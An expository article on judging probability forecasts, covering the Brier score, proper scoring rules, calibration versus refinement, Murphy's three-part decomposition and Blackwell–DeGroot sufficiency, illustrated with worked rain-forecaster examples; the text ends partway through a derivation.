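# Calibration and refinement: the separate components of forecast quality, and why a calibrated forecast can be beaten by a better-informed aggregate

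## Probability forecasts, the Brier score and calibration

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver today or a 20% chance that a patient returns to hospital within a month. Weather forecasters were already issuing such numbers a century ago, and much of the theory of how to judge them grew out of meteorology. Statisticians, doctors and builders of machine-learning systems now use the same tools. Good probability forecasts combine calibration and refinement. Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and the frequencies that follow. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Perfectly calibrated forecasts can lack refinement and so give people no new information.

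When a forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast "wasn't wrong, because it didn't say rain was certain", as the Met Office, the British weather service, used to explain on its website (quoted in Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021, *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*). A single day can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, so other probability forecasts have to be judged over many events. If 100 events each have a forecast of 0.6, one expects about 60 of them to occur, and if each has a forecast of 0.9, about 90 (Höltgen, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*).

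### The Brier score

The usual way to score a record comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

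Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*p* − *y*)² over all *n* forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Monday and it rains. The squared gap is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. On Tuesday the forecaster says 20% and it stays dry, which gives 0.04. On Wednesday the forecaster says 50% and it rains, which gives 0.25. The Brier score for the three days is 0.10. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

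Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones. In the 1950 paper, ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% each time, for a modern score of 0.21. Even that would have required knowing the frequency of rain in advance.

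That last figure follows a general rule. A forecaster who always states the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the event in the occasions judged, scores the base rate times one minus the base rate. For an event that happens one time in ten, the score is 0.09, which is slightly better than the three-day record above but takes no skill. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does not score 0. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and used those probabilities as the forecasts. The median score was 0.167. A Brier score therefore means little by itself. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that two scores are directly comparable when they refer to the same set of situations.

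### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Let *q* be the probability the forecaster believes and *p* the one the forecaster states. With probability *q* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *p*)²; with probability 1 − *q* it does not and the penalty is *p*². The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines:

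Expected score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The stated probability *p* has no effect on *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters minimize their expected Brier score only by stating the probability they believe.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% and announces *p* then has an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p* = 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is smallest at *p* = 0. Under this rule, anyone who thought rain less likely than not would do best to forecast 0%.

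Other proper rules exist, including the logarithmic score, but *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) still describes Brier's quadratic rule as the standard and most widely used one. A practical weakness of the rule is that small differences between forecasts take long records to detect. An error of 0.1 in the stated probability raises the expected score by only 0.01, which chance can easily hide. When Hoessly added a random error of up to 0.2 in either direction to every perfect forecast, the median score rose only from 0.167 to 0.179, while chance variation in the outcomes alone spread the perfect forecaster's score from 0.144 to 0.190 in samples of 300 events.

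### Calibration

The standard definition of calibration compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls forecasters well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which they assign a probability of 30% occur in the long run, and likewise for every other probability they use. On a plot of observed frequency against stated probability, a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

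Under this definition, calibration depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes. It does not require a particular Tuesday to have a "true" probability of rain, an idea that Dawid doubts has much practical meaning. Two forecasters can therefore give different probabilities for the same day and both be calibrated.

Checking calibration on real data requires grouping forecasts of similar probability. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 7 of his 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23% of them. It followed 6 of the 18 between 30% and 39% (33%) and 8 of the 15 between 40% and 49% (53%). The last rate is above its forecast range, but a true rate of 45% would produce about 7 rainy days in 15 on average, so the one extra day is not evidence of miscalibration. Wider groups would each contain more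 days but would combine less similar forecasts.

### Two calibrated forecasters

In this example, it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 10% on 60 days, 6 of which are rainy, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of which are rainy. Both are calibrated. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome add up as follows.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Days | Rainy days | Sum of squared gaps |
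|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09 = 21.0 |
| B | 10% | 60 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 54 × 0.01 = 5.4 |
| B | 60% | 40 | 24 | 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 9.6 |

Dividing by 100 gives A a Brier score of 0.21 and B a score of 0.15.

A needs no forecasting skill to be calibrated, because anyone who looks up how often it rains and repeats that figure will be calibrated as long as the climate doesn't change. Dawid gives this as the reason calibration alone doesn't make forecasts good. Brier had made much the same point in 1950, adding that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

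A forecast's usefulness depends on the decisions it changes. In Höltgen's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and being caught in the rain without one causes 3, so carrying it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone who follows A's forecasts carries it every day and loses 70 units over the 100 days, one for each dry day. Someone who follows B's leaves it at home on the 60 days at 10%, gets wet on 6 of them (18 units), and carries it unnecessarily on 16 of the other 40 (16 units), for a total loss of 34. B's forecasts help only people whose threshold for carrying an umbrella falls between 10% and 60%. For them, A's forecasts add nothing to the base rate. A person who would carry an umbrella at a 5% chance of rain, or only at 80%, behaves the same way whichever forecaster they follow.

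Calibration still matters. Suppose a forecaster sorts the days exactly as B does but says 20% where B says 60%. The forecasts contain the same information as B's, but an umbrella owner who takes them at face value never carries an umbrella and loses 90 units, more than with A. The Brier score is 0.214, slightly worse than A's. Some researchers have argued that calibration means little beyond giving forecaster and listener a common interpretation of the numbers. Höltgen replies that of two forecasters who discriminate equally well, the calibrated one guarantees better decisions, and the umbrella example supports this.

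*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) describes forecasting as sorting days into bins and then putting a label on each bin. It gives an example in which good sorting outweighs bad labels. Rain falls on every odd day and never on even ones. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated and scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is badly calibrated, since the actual frequencies are 100% and 0%, but scores 0.0625. The example contradicts the belief that a low Brier score shows good calibration, which Hoessly lists among the common misconceptions in medical research.

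### Vocabulary

Writers on forecasting use "calibration", "reliability" and, in some older meteorology, "validity" for the match between stated probability and observed frequency. Despite its name, the reliability term, one of three parts into which the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score, measures the departure from calibration, so a smaller value is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on people's judgments of blood cells, uses the clearer name "calibration error" for this term.

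The words for what B has and A lacks are harder to keep apart, because they denote related things that differ.

- Resolution concerns outcomes, grouped by forecast. It rains on 10% of the days when B says 10% and on 60% of the days when B says 60%, and both figures are far from the base rate of 30%. All of A's days form one group at the base rate itself, so A has no resolution.
- Discrimination concerns forecasts, grouped by outcome. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026), a paper on reading brain signals, calls it the converse of resolution. B's average forecast was 50% on the 30 rainy days and about 21% on the 70 dry ones. A's was 30% on both.
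- Sharpness concerns the forecasts alone: how far the stated probabilities lie from the base rate, whatever then happens. A person who calls every coin toss with 100% confidence is as sharp as anyone can be and has no resolution.
- Refinement is how much a forecaster's stated probabilities separate likely from unlikely events. As a number, the refinement score of Foster and Hart is the variance that remains among days with the same forecast, so a lower score is better. It is 0.21 for A and 0.15 for B. Statisticians also use "more refined" for a formal ordering of calibrated forecasters.

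For a calibrated forecaster, sharpness and resolution are the same, because the stated probability in each group is the observed frequency. That may be why writers use the terms inconsistently. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that "sharpness" is another name for the resolution term, and Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, gives both "sharpness" and "resolution" as synonyms for refinement. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* uses "discrimination" for resolution. *Forecast verification*, a website that meteorologists maintain, defines resolution, sharpness and discrimination separately.

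### What B knows

A and B are equally calibrated, but B's Brier score is better by 0.06. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, write that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. The forecaster who said 20% instead of 60% can match B through recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability. A always gives the same probability, and it already matches how often it rains, so A can catch up only by learning something that distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

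One way to learn it is from other forecasters, and B can do this too. B's 60% days include 16 dry ones that B could not pick out, and someone else might have seen a sign that B missed. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, constructed an extreme case in which two calibrated experts only ever say 25% or 75%, yet their forecasts together reveal the outcome with certainty. Real forecasters' information will rarely combine so completely. What each forecaster knows that the others do not determines how much a listener can gain by hearing several of them, and how to combine their forecasts without losing information.

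## Murphy's proof that the Brier score has three parts

B's Brier score is 0.06 better than A's entirely because B sorts the days better. Meteorologists worked out the algebra behind this between 1963 and 1973. Sanders (1963), in *On Subjective Probability Forecasting*, divided the forecaster's work into two tasks: sorting occasions into categories from less to more likely, and labelling each category with a probability. Sanders showed that the Brier score is the sum of one measure for each task. Allan Murphy published further partitions of the score in 1972, and in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) he divided it into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Yates (1982) reviewed these partitions for psychologists in *External Correspondence* and thought Murphy's 1973 partition was the most widely used in psychological research.

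### Sanders's two parts

Suppose a forecaster uses only a limited set of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Put all the occasions with the same stated probability into one group. For each group, let *p* be the stated probability, *f* the frequency with which the event happened, and *w* the group's share of all the forecasts. As before, *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0. Adding and subtracting *f* changes nothing:

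*y* − *p* = (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *p*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*y* − *p*)² = (*y* − *f*)² + 2(*y* − *f*)(*f* − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Now average over the group. The middle term disappears, because *f* − *p* is the same on every occasion and *y* − *f* averages zero (*f* is the average of *y*). In the term (*y* − *f*)², the gap is 1 − *f* on a fraction *f* of the occasions and *f* on the rest, so the average is *f*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *f*)*f*², which simplifies to *f*(1 − *f*). Weighting each group by its share and adding up gives Sanders's split:

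Brier score = sum of *w*(*p* − *f*)² + sum of *w* *f*(1 − *f*)

The sum of *w*(*p* − *f*)² is the reliability term. The sum of *w* *f*(1 − *f*) is the refinement score, the variance in outcomes that remains among occasions with the same forecast.

A third forecaster, C, illustrates both components. C sorts the 100 days exactly as B does but says 0% where B says 10%, and 90% where B says 60%. It rains on 24 of the 40 days at 90%, so the squared gaps sum to 24 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.81 = 13.2, an average of 0.33. The formula also gives (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. On the 60 days at 0%, the average is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Weighting these averages by 0.4 and 0.6 gives C a Brier score of 0.192, of which 0.042 is reliability and 0.15 is refinement.

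Yates points out that the forecaster influences the refinement score, even though it contains only frequencies of outcomes, by deciding which occasions go into which group. The score is zero when no group mixes occasions on which the event happened with occasions on which it did not, whatever probabilities label the groups. In Yates's deliberately absurd example, a market analyst states an even multiple of ten percent (0%, 20%, 40%) whenever the Dow Jones average is about to rise and an odd multiple whenever it is not. These probabilities cannot be taken at face value, but they sort the occasions perfectly, so the refinement score is zero.

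### Murphy's third part

A forecaster can get a low refinement score without distinguishing one day from another. Where it rains one day in fifty, for example, a forecaster who says 2% every day has a refinement score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, far better than B's 0.15. Murphy's 1973 version separates the difficulty of the occasions from the forecaster's skill at sorting them.

The step is an application of the law of total variance, which holds that the variance of a set of numbers is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. For outcomes of 0 and 1 with base rate *b*, the total variance is *b*(1 − *b*). Writing *y* − *b* as (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *b*), squaring and averaging makes the middle term vanish for the same reason as before, and leaves

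*b*(1 − *b*) = sum of *w* *f*(1 − *f*) + sum of *w*(*f* − *b*)²

The refinement score is therefore *b*(1 − *b*) minus the sum of *w*(*f* − *b*)². Substituting this into Sanders's split gives Murphy's identity:

Brier score = sum of *w*(*p* − *f*)² − sum of *w*(*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The identity is exact for any finite record, and the proof assumes nothing about how the forecaster chose the forecasts or whether each day has a true probability of rain.

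According to Murphy's abstract, the new measure of reliability is equivalent to the old one, but the new measure of resolution is not. The change doesn't affect how forecasters rank in sorting on a single set of occasions, since *b*(1 − *b*) is the same for everyone, but it matters when comparing forecasters across different sets. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one with a Brier score of 0.13 and the other with 0.23. Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, so the uncertainty term was 0.09, and the diagnostician did 0.04 worse than someone who stated the base rate for every patient. Of the second diagnostician's patients, 45% had the disease, so the uncertainty term was 0.2475, and the diagnostician beat the base rate by 0.0175 despite the worse Brier score.

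Readers of older papers can confuse two quantities called "resolution". Sanders used the word for the refinement score, which forecasters should make small, whereas Murphy's resolution should be large. Yates distinguishes them as "Sanders resolution" and "Murphy resolution".

### A, B and C compared

For all three forecasters the base rate is 30% and the uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A has one group, whose frequency is the base rate, so A's resolution is zero. B and C have the same groups and therefore the same resolution:

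0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% and 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0% and 90% | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

C is badly miscalibrated and still beats the calibrated A. In general, a forecaster scores better than always forecasting the base rate whenever resolution exceeds the reliability term. The forecaster from the previous section who sorted like B but said 20% in place of 60% had a reliability term of 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.064, slightly more than the resolution of 0.06, and so scored 0.214 and lost to A. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because they have no resolution and (0.5 − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.25 for every *b*.

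Whether C's exaggeration does any harm depends on the listener. The umbrella owner whose threshold is 25% makes the same choices with C's forecasts as with B's and loses the same 34 units. Someone with a threshold of 5%, to whom a soaking is 19 times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, would carry it every day with B's forecasts and lose 70 units. With C's forecasts, the same person would leave it at home on the 60 days at 0%, get wet on 6 of them (114 units), carry it needlessly on 16 of the other 40 days (16 units), and lose 130 units in all.

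Sanders measured a forecaster's skill as the percentage improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the climatological probability, the event's long-run frequency. When that frequency matches the base rate of the record, skill equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. A's skill is zero, B's is 29% and C's is 9%. Sanders applied the measure to many short-range forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even inexperienced forecasters showed skill, except on events that happened very rarely or nearly always. The averaged judgments of two or more comparably experienced forecasters showed more skill than the best individual's forecasts.

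### Siegert's shorter derivation

Murphy's own derivation was long, with repeated quadratic equations and geometrical arguments. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts for the same occasions: the ones the forecaster issued, the recalibrated ones (each *p* replaced by its *f*) and the base rate repeated every time. For any three numbers it is true that

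issued = (issued − recalibrated) − (base rate − recalibrated) + base rate

where each word stands for the Brier score of that set of forecasts. What remains is to show that the brackets are Murphy's terms. In each group the issued forecasts score (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*) and the recalibrated ones score *f*(1 − *f*), so the difference between them is the reliability term. Stating *b* throughout scores (*b* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*) in each group, so the margin by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate is the resolution. The base-rate forecasts score *b*(1 − *b*) overall, which is the uncertainty. For C the three scores are 0.192, 0.15 and 0.21, and the subtractions give 0.042, 0.06 and 0.21 again.

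Written this way, reliability is how much bad labels worsened the forecaster's score, and resolution is how much the sorting would improve the score with the best labels. The derivation also shows that the parts depend on how the forecasts are recalibrated and what they are compared with. Siegert took forecasts from a climate model for 27 European summers and asked each year whether the summer would be warmer than the one before. The issued probabilities scored 0.139. Recalibrating them in five bins lowered the score to 0.116, which gave a reliability of about 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125. Recalibrating with a smooth curve gave a score of 0.128, a reliability of only 0.010 and a resolution of 0.113. With four to eight summers in a bin, some of the apparent gain from binning is surely due to chance, a bias that affects any short record.

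The base rate can be too weak a standard of comparison. European summers warmed over those years, so a forecast based on the previous summer could beat the average of the period. Siegert compared forecasts of the temperature itself with both standards, using a proper score for whole distributions that is measured in units of temperature. The resolution was 0.079 kelvin relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 kelvin relative to a simple forecast from the previous summer's temperature, so nearly half of the original resolution came from the trend rather than the climate model.

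### Forecasts that never repeat

The derivation groups occasions by forecast, but a forecaster who says 31.7% today and 28.4% tomorrow may never use the same number twice. Each group then contains one occasion, so every observed frequency *f* is 0 or 1, and resolution equals uncertainty. The identity still holds, but the whole Brier score counts as reliability, even if the forecaster states the true probability every time. The usual remedy is to bin nearby forecasts.

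Yates found a split that needs no groups. Expanding the average of (*p* − *y*)² directly gives

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + variance of the forecasts + (average forecast − *b*)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The covariance measures how much higher the forecasts are when the event is going to happen, and Yates calls it "the heart of forecasting skill". C's average forecast is 36%, although it rains on 30% of days, and the four terms are 0.21 + 0.1944 + 0.0036 − 0.216 = 0.192. These terms are harder to interpret than Murphy's, because variance in the forecasts worsens the score but covariance is impossible without it. B's forecasts have a variance of 0.06 and a covariance with the outcomes of 0.06, so the variance adds 0.06 to the score and the covariance, which is subtracted twice, removes 0.12. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira,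 2026) regroups the terms so that none can be negative. The new terms measure the mismatch between the spread of the forecasts and that of the outcomes, how far their correlation falls short of 1, and the gap between their averages. For C these are 0.0003, 0.1881 and 0.0036. Neither version shows how much of the score recalibration would remove, as Murphy's does.

### What recalibration can and cannot do

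A listener who knows C's record can replace 0% with 10% and 90% with 60%. This turns C's forecasts into B's and lowers the score from 0.192 to 0.15. No other relabelling gives a lower score, because the stated numbers affect the score only through the squares (*p* − *f*)², which are smallest when *p* equals *f*. Foster and Hart therefore describe the refinement score as the lowest score that anyone can reach by relabelling the groups.

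Randomizing would not help either. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, considered a listener who hears a forecaster's predictions, has no other information about the weather, and may randomize, for instance by turning each 90% into 50% on some days and 70% on others. The listener's average score within a group is then a weighted average of the scores of the numbers used, so it can't be better than the score of the best number, *f*. If the rules allow only certain numbers, such as multiples of 10%, the listener should choose the permitted number with the best expected score, which for the Brier score is the one nearest to *f*. A group with an observed frequency of 23% would get 20%, which makes its average score 0.0009 worse than 23% would.

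How much a forecaster can gain from recalibration depends on the sorting they have already done. The analyst with the even and odd multiples would score a perfect 0 after recalibration, while A would gain nothing. A listener also has to learn the observed frequencies from past forecasts, and correcting forecasts as they arrive is harder than correcting them afterwards.

Recalibration leaves resolution unchanged because it leaves the groups alone. If two groups happen to have the same observed frequency, it gives them the same label and in effect merges them, which is harmless. Merging groups with different frequencies is not. Suppose two groups have shares *w* and *v* of the forecasts and observed frequencies *f* and *g*. Giving both the same probability lowers resolution by

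*wv*/(*w* + *v*) × (*f* − *g*)²

which is zero only if *f* equals *g*. Merging B's two groups costs 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.06, all the resolution B has, and turns B into A. Siegert's summers include a case where merging is free. In one bin the climate model's average probability of a warmer summer was 24% and in the next it was 54%, but in both bins one summer in four was warmer. The model had drawn a distinction that, in this small record, corresponded to nothing.

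Recalibration methods that merge forecasts can seriously damage forecast quality. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reexamined an experiment in which Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated seven neural networks that classify pictures by giving a probability to every category. One method, histogram binning, sorts the probabilities for a category into a fixed number of bins and replaces all those in a bin with the observed frequency there. Gupta and Ramdas judged the methods by calibration error alone, and histogram binning came out best when its results were not rescaled to add up to 100%. Resin computed the Brier score and its parts from the same predictions. The figures below, for the set with 100 categories, are averaged over the networks and multiplied by 100.

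| Method | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| Histogram binning, rescaled | 0.036 | 0.494 | 0.532 | 48.3% |
| Smoothed rising curve, rescaled | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Binning removed nearly all of the miscalibration but more than doubled the Brier score, because it grouped probabilities that the networks had kept separate. Resin's preferred method fits a rising curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies and smooths out its flat steps, so that different forecasts stay different. It kept all the resolution and slightly improved the score. Recalibration could improve the score only a little, because the networks' reliability term was already small.

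A forecaster can lose information in the same way before stating a number. Suppose the barometer divides B's 40 days at 60% into 20 on which it rains 16 times and 20 on which it rains 8 times. Someone who used the barometer would say 80% and 40% and would score 0.134. B gives both kinds of day the same probability, and this coarser forecast scores 0.016 worse. B's calibration plot doesn't show the loss, because its points lie exactly on the diagonal. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates this loss, which comes from compressing information the forecaster could have used, from miscalibration, and points out that calibration curves cannot reveal it. Foster and Hart's proof also covers this case, because it allows groups finer than the forecasts. When the days are grouped by the barometer, B's score of 0.15 consists of 0.134 for refinement and 0.016 for mislabelling, although B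 is calibrated on the groups that B's own forecasts create.

### Other proper scoring rules

Very little in the proof depends on squares. Take any proper scoring rule and let *s*(*p*, *f*) be the average penalty in a group where the forecaster states *p* and the event happens with frequency *f*. Let *e*(*f*) be the penalty for stating *f* itself, and let *d*(*p*, *f*) = *s*(*p*, *f*) − *e*(*f*) be the extra penalty for stating *p* instead. A rule is proper exactly when *d* is never negative. Adding up over the groups gives two parts at once:

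Average score = sum of *w* *d*(*p*, *f*) + sum of *w* *e*(*f*)

For the third part, consider a forecaster who states the base rate *b* every time. This forecaster's average score is *e*(*b*), and by the same formula it is also the sum of *w* *d*(*b*, *f*) plus the sum of *w* *e*(*f*). Therefore

Average score = sum of *w* *d*(*p*, *f*) − sum of *w* *d*(*b*, *f*) + *e*(*b*)

and the terms are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the Brier score, *d*(*p*, *f*) is (*p* − *f*)² and *e*(*f*) is *f*(1 − *f*). DeGroot and Fienberg proved the two-part version for all proper rules and events that either happen or don't. Bröcker proved the three-part version for any finite number of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine, and learned of the earlier result only late in the writing, since few atmospheric scientists knew of it.

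The logarithmic score charges −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Its parts are:

Reliability = sum of *w* [*f* ln(*f*/*p*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*))]

Resolution = sum of *w* [*f* ln(*f*/*b*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *b*))]

Uncertainty = −*b* ln *b* − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *b*)

In information theory, the uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, and the expressions in square brackets are relative entropies, also called Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* presented this version to help meteorologists accept the logarithmic score, since they already knew the three parts.

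On the 100 days, A's logarithmic score is 0.611, which consists entirely of uncertainty. B has a resolution of 0.147 and scores 0.464. C's score is infinite, because C said 0% on six days when it rained, and −ln 0 is infinite. C has the same resolution as B, so only its reliability term is infinite, and recalibration removes that term. Had C said 1% instead of 0%, the reliability term would be 0.211 and the score 0.675, worse than A's. With those same 1% forecasts, C's Brier score would be 0.191, better than A's. Proper rules agree on what counts as calibrated, but they penalize miscalibration differently, so they can disagree about whether a miscalibrated forecaster with good resolution is better than a calibrated one with none.

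Proper scoring rules can also rank two calibrated forecasters differently. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One calibrated forecaster says 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half. Another is certain and right on 30 days and says 50% on the remaining 70, half of which are wet. The Brier score is better for the first forecaster (0.16 against 0.175), while the logarithmic score is better for the second (0.485 against 0.500). Foster and Hart give a similar example with a different rule and conclude that higher refinement under one proper rule need not mean higher refinement under another. Some comparisons come out the same under every proper rule. Bröcker proves that if one forecast is a function of another, as A's constant 30% is of B's forecasts, the first never has more resolution than the second.

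Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extended the split to forecasts that are not probabilities, such as a single figure for next year's inflation, and used it to study why economic forecasts get worse so quickly as they look further ahead. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll of American economists, the average forecasts of inflation and economic growth are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration for either quarter. The whole drop came from resolution, so recalibration could not have helped. The economists still clearly beat standard statistical models extrapolating from past values, which suggests that the information they lacked was hard for anyone to get.

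## Proofs about what calibrated forecasters know, alone and together

Recalibration cannot add resolution, so any difference in score between two calibrated forecasters comes from how well they tell one occasion from another. However, two proper scoring rules can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. To compare forecasters in a way that does not depend on the choice of rule, DeGroot and Fienberg used a theory that David Blackwell had developed for comparing experiments. The theory ranks some pairs of calibrated forecasters for every purpose and leaves other pairs unranked. It applies only to forecasters taken one at a time, because how much a listener can learn from two of them together depends on facts that their separate records do not contain.

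### Imitating a forecaster by adding noise

Forecaster B says 10% on 60 days, 6 of them rainy, and 60% on 40 days, 24 of them rainy. Suppose an imitator who knows nothing about the weather except B's forecasts says 20% whenever B says 10%. When B says 60%, the imitator picks at random, saying 20% with probability 3/8 and 60% with probability 5/8. On average the imitator says 20% on 75 days, of which 6 + 9 = 15 are rainy, and 60% on 25 days, of which 15 are rainy. Both frequencies match the forecasts, so the imitator is calibrated. Forecaster D has never heard of B but has exactly this record, which gives D a Brier score of 0.18.

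DeGroot and Fienberg call one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if a listener could imitate the other's forecasts in this way. Let *w*(*x*) be the share of days on which the more refined forecaster says *x*, let *v*(*y*) be the share on which the less refined one says *y*, and let *h*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the imitator announces *y* after hearing *x*. The definition requires some *h* for which, at every *y*,

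sum over *x* of *h*(*y* | *x*) *w*(*x*) = *v*(*y*)

sum over *x* of *h*(*y* | *x*) *x* *w*(*x*) = *y* *v*(*y*)

Under the first equation, the imitator announces each number as often as the less refined forecaster does. Under the second, the event happens on a fraction *y* of the days when the imitator announces *y*, so the imitator is calibrated too. DeGroot stresses that the imitator matches the forecaster's record but need not match the forecast on any particular day.

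B's record can also be produced by splitting the imitator's forecasts. On the 75 days when the imitator says 20%, B says 10% on 60 and 60% on 15, which average 20%. In general, one forecaster is at least as refined as another exactly when the first one's record can be produced by splitting each of the other's forecasts into several numbers with the same average. Economists call such a split a mean-preserving spread.

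The forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is at the top of the ordering, and A, who always states the base rate, is at the bottom. If forecasts must be multiples of 10% and the base rate is 23%, no calibrated forecaster can give the same forecast every day. The least refined calibrated forecaster says 20% on 70 days in 100 and 30% on the other 30.

### Blackwell's comparison

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats an experiment as an observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. A blood test is an experiment in this sense, because a positive result is more likely if the patient has the disease. A rain forecast is also an experiment, where the state is rain or no rain and the observation is the number the forecaster announces.

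Blackwell related two ways of saying that one experiment is better than another. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had proposed calling an experiment more informative if, for every decision problem, people can do at least as well with it as with the other experiment. Blackwell's own criterion, sufficiency, is that someone who has seen the result of the better experiment can imitate the result of the other by randomizing, without knowing the state. Sufficiency implies the first property, because a person who can imitate the other experiment can also copy the decisions its users would make. The converse is harder to prove. In 1951 Blackwell proved it for problems with two possible states, such as rain and no rain, but did not know whether it held in general. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953)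 removed that restriction.

DeGroot and Fienberg show that for calibrated forecasters, "at least as refined" and "sufficient" mean the same thing. Every user therefore does at least as well with the more refined forecaster. If one forecaster's forecasts can't be used to imitate another's, some user does worse with the first than with the second. Sufficiency also applies to forecasters who are not calibrated. C, who sorts the days as B does but gives them the wrong probabilities, is exactly as informative as B.

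### Two tests for refinement

Searching for a suitable *h* is awkward, and simpler tests exist. One follows from looking at users with a yes-or-no decision. Take a user who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds a threshold *t*. Choose the units so that carrying it on a dry day costs *t* and getting wet costs 1 − *t*. On days when a calibrated forecaster says *x*, carrying the umbrella costs (1 − *x*)*t* on average and leaving it at home costs *x*(1 − *t*). The difference is

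(1 − *x*)*t* − *x*(1 − *t*) = *t* − *x*

The user therefore saves *t* − *x*, compared with carrying the umbrella every day, whenever the forecast is below *t*, and saves nothing otherwise. The total saving is

*S*(*t*) = sum of *w*(*x*)(*t* − *x*) over all forecasts *x* below *t*

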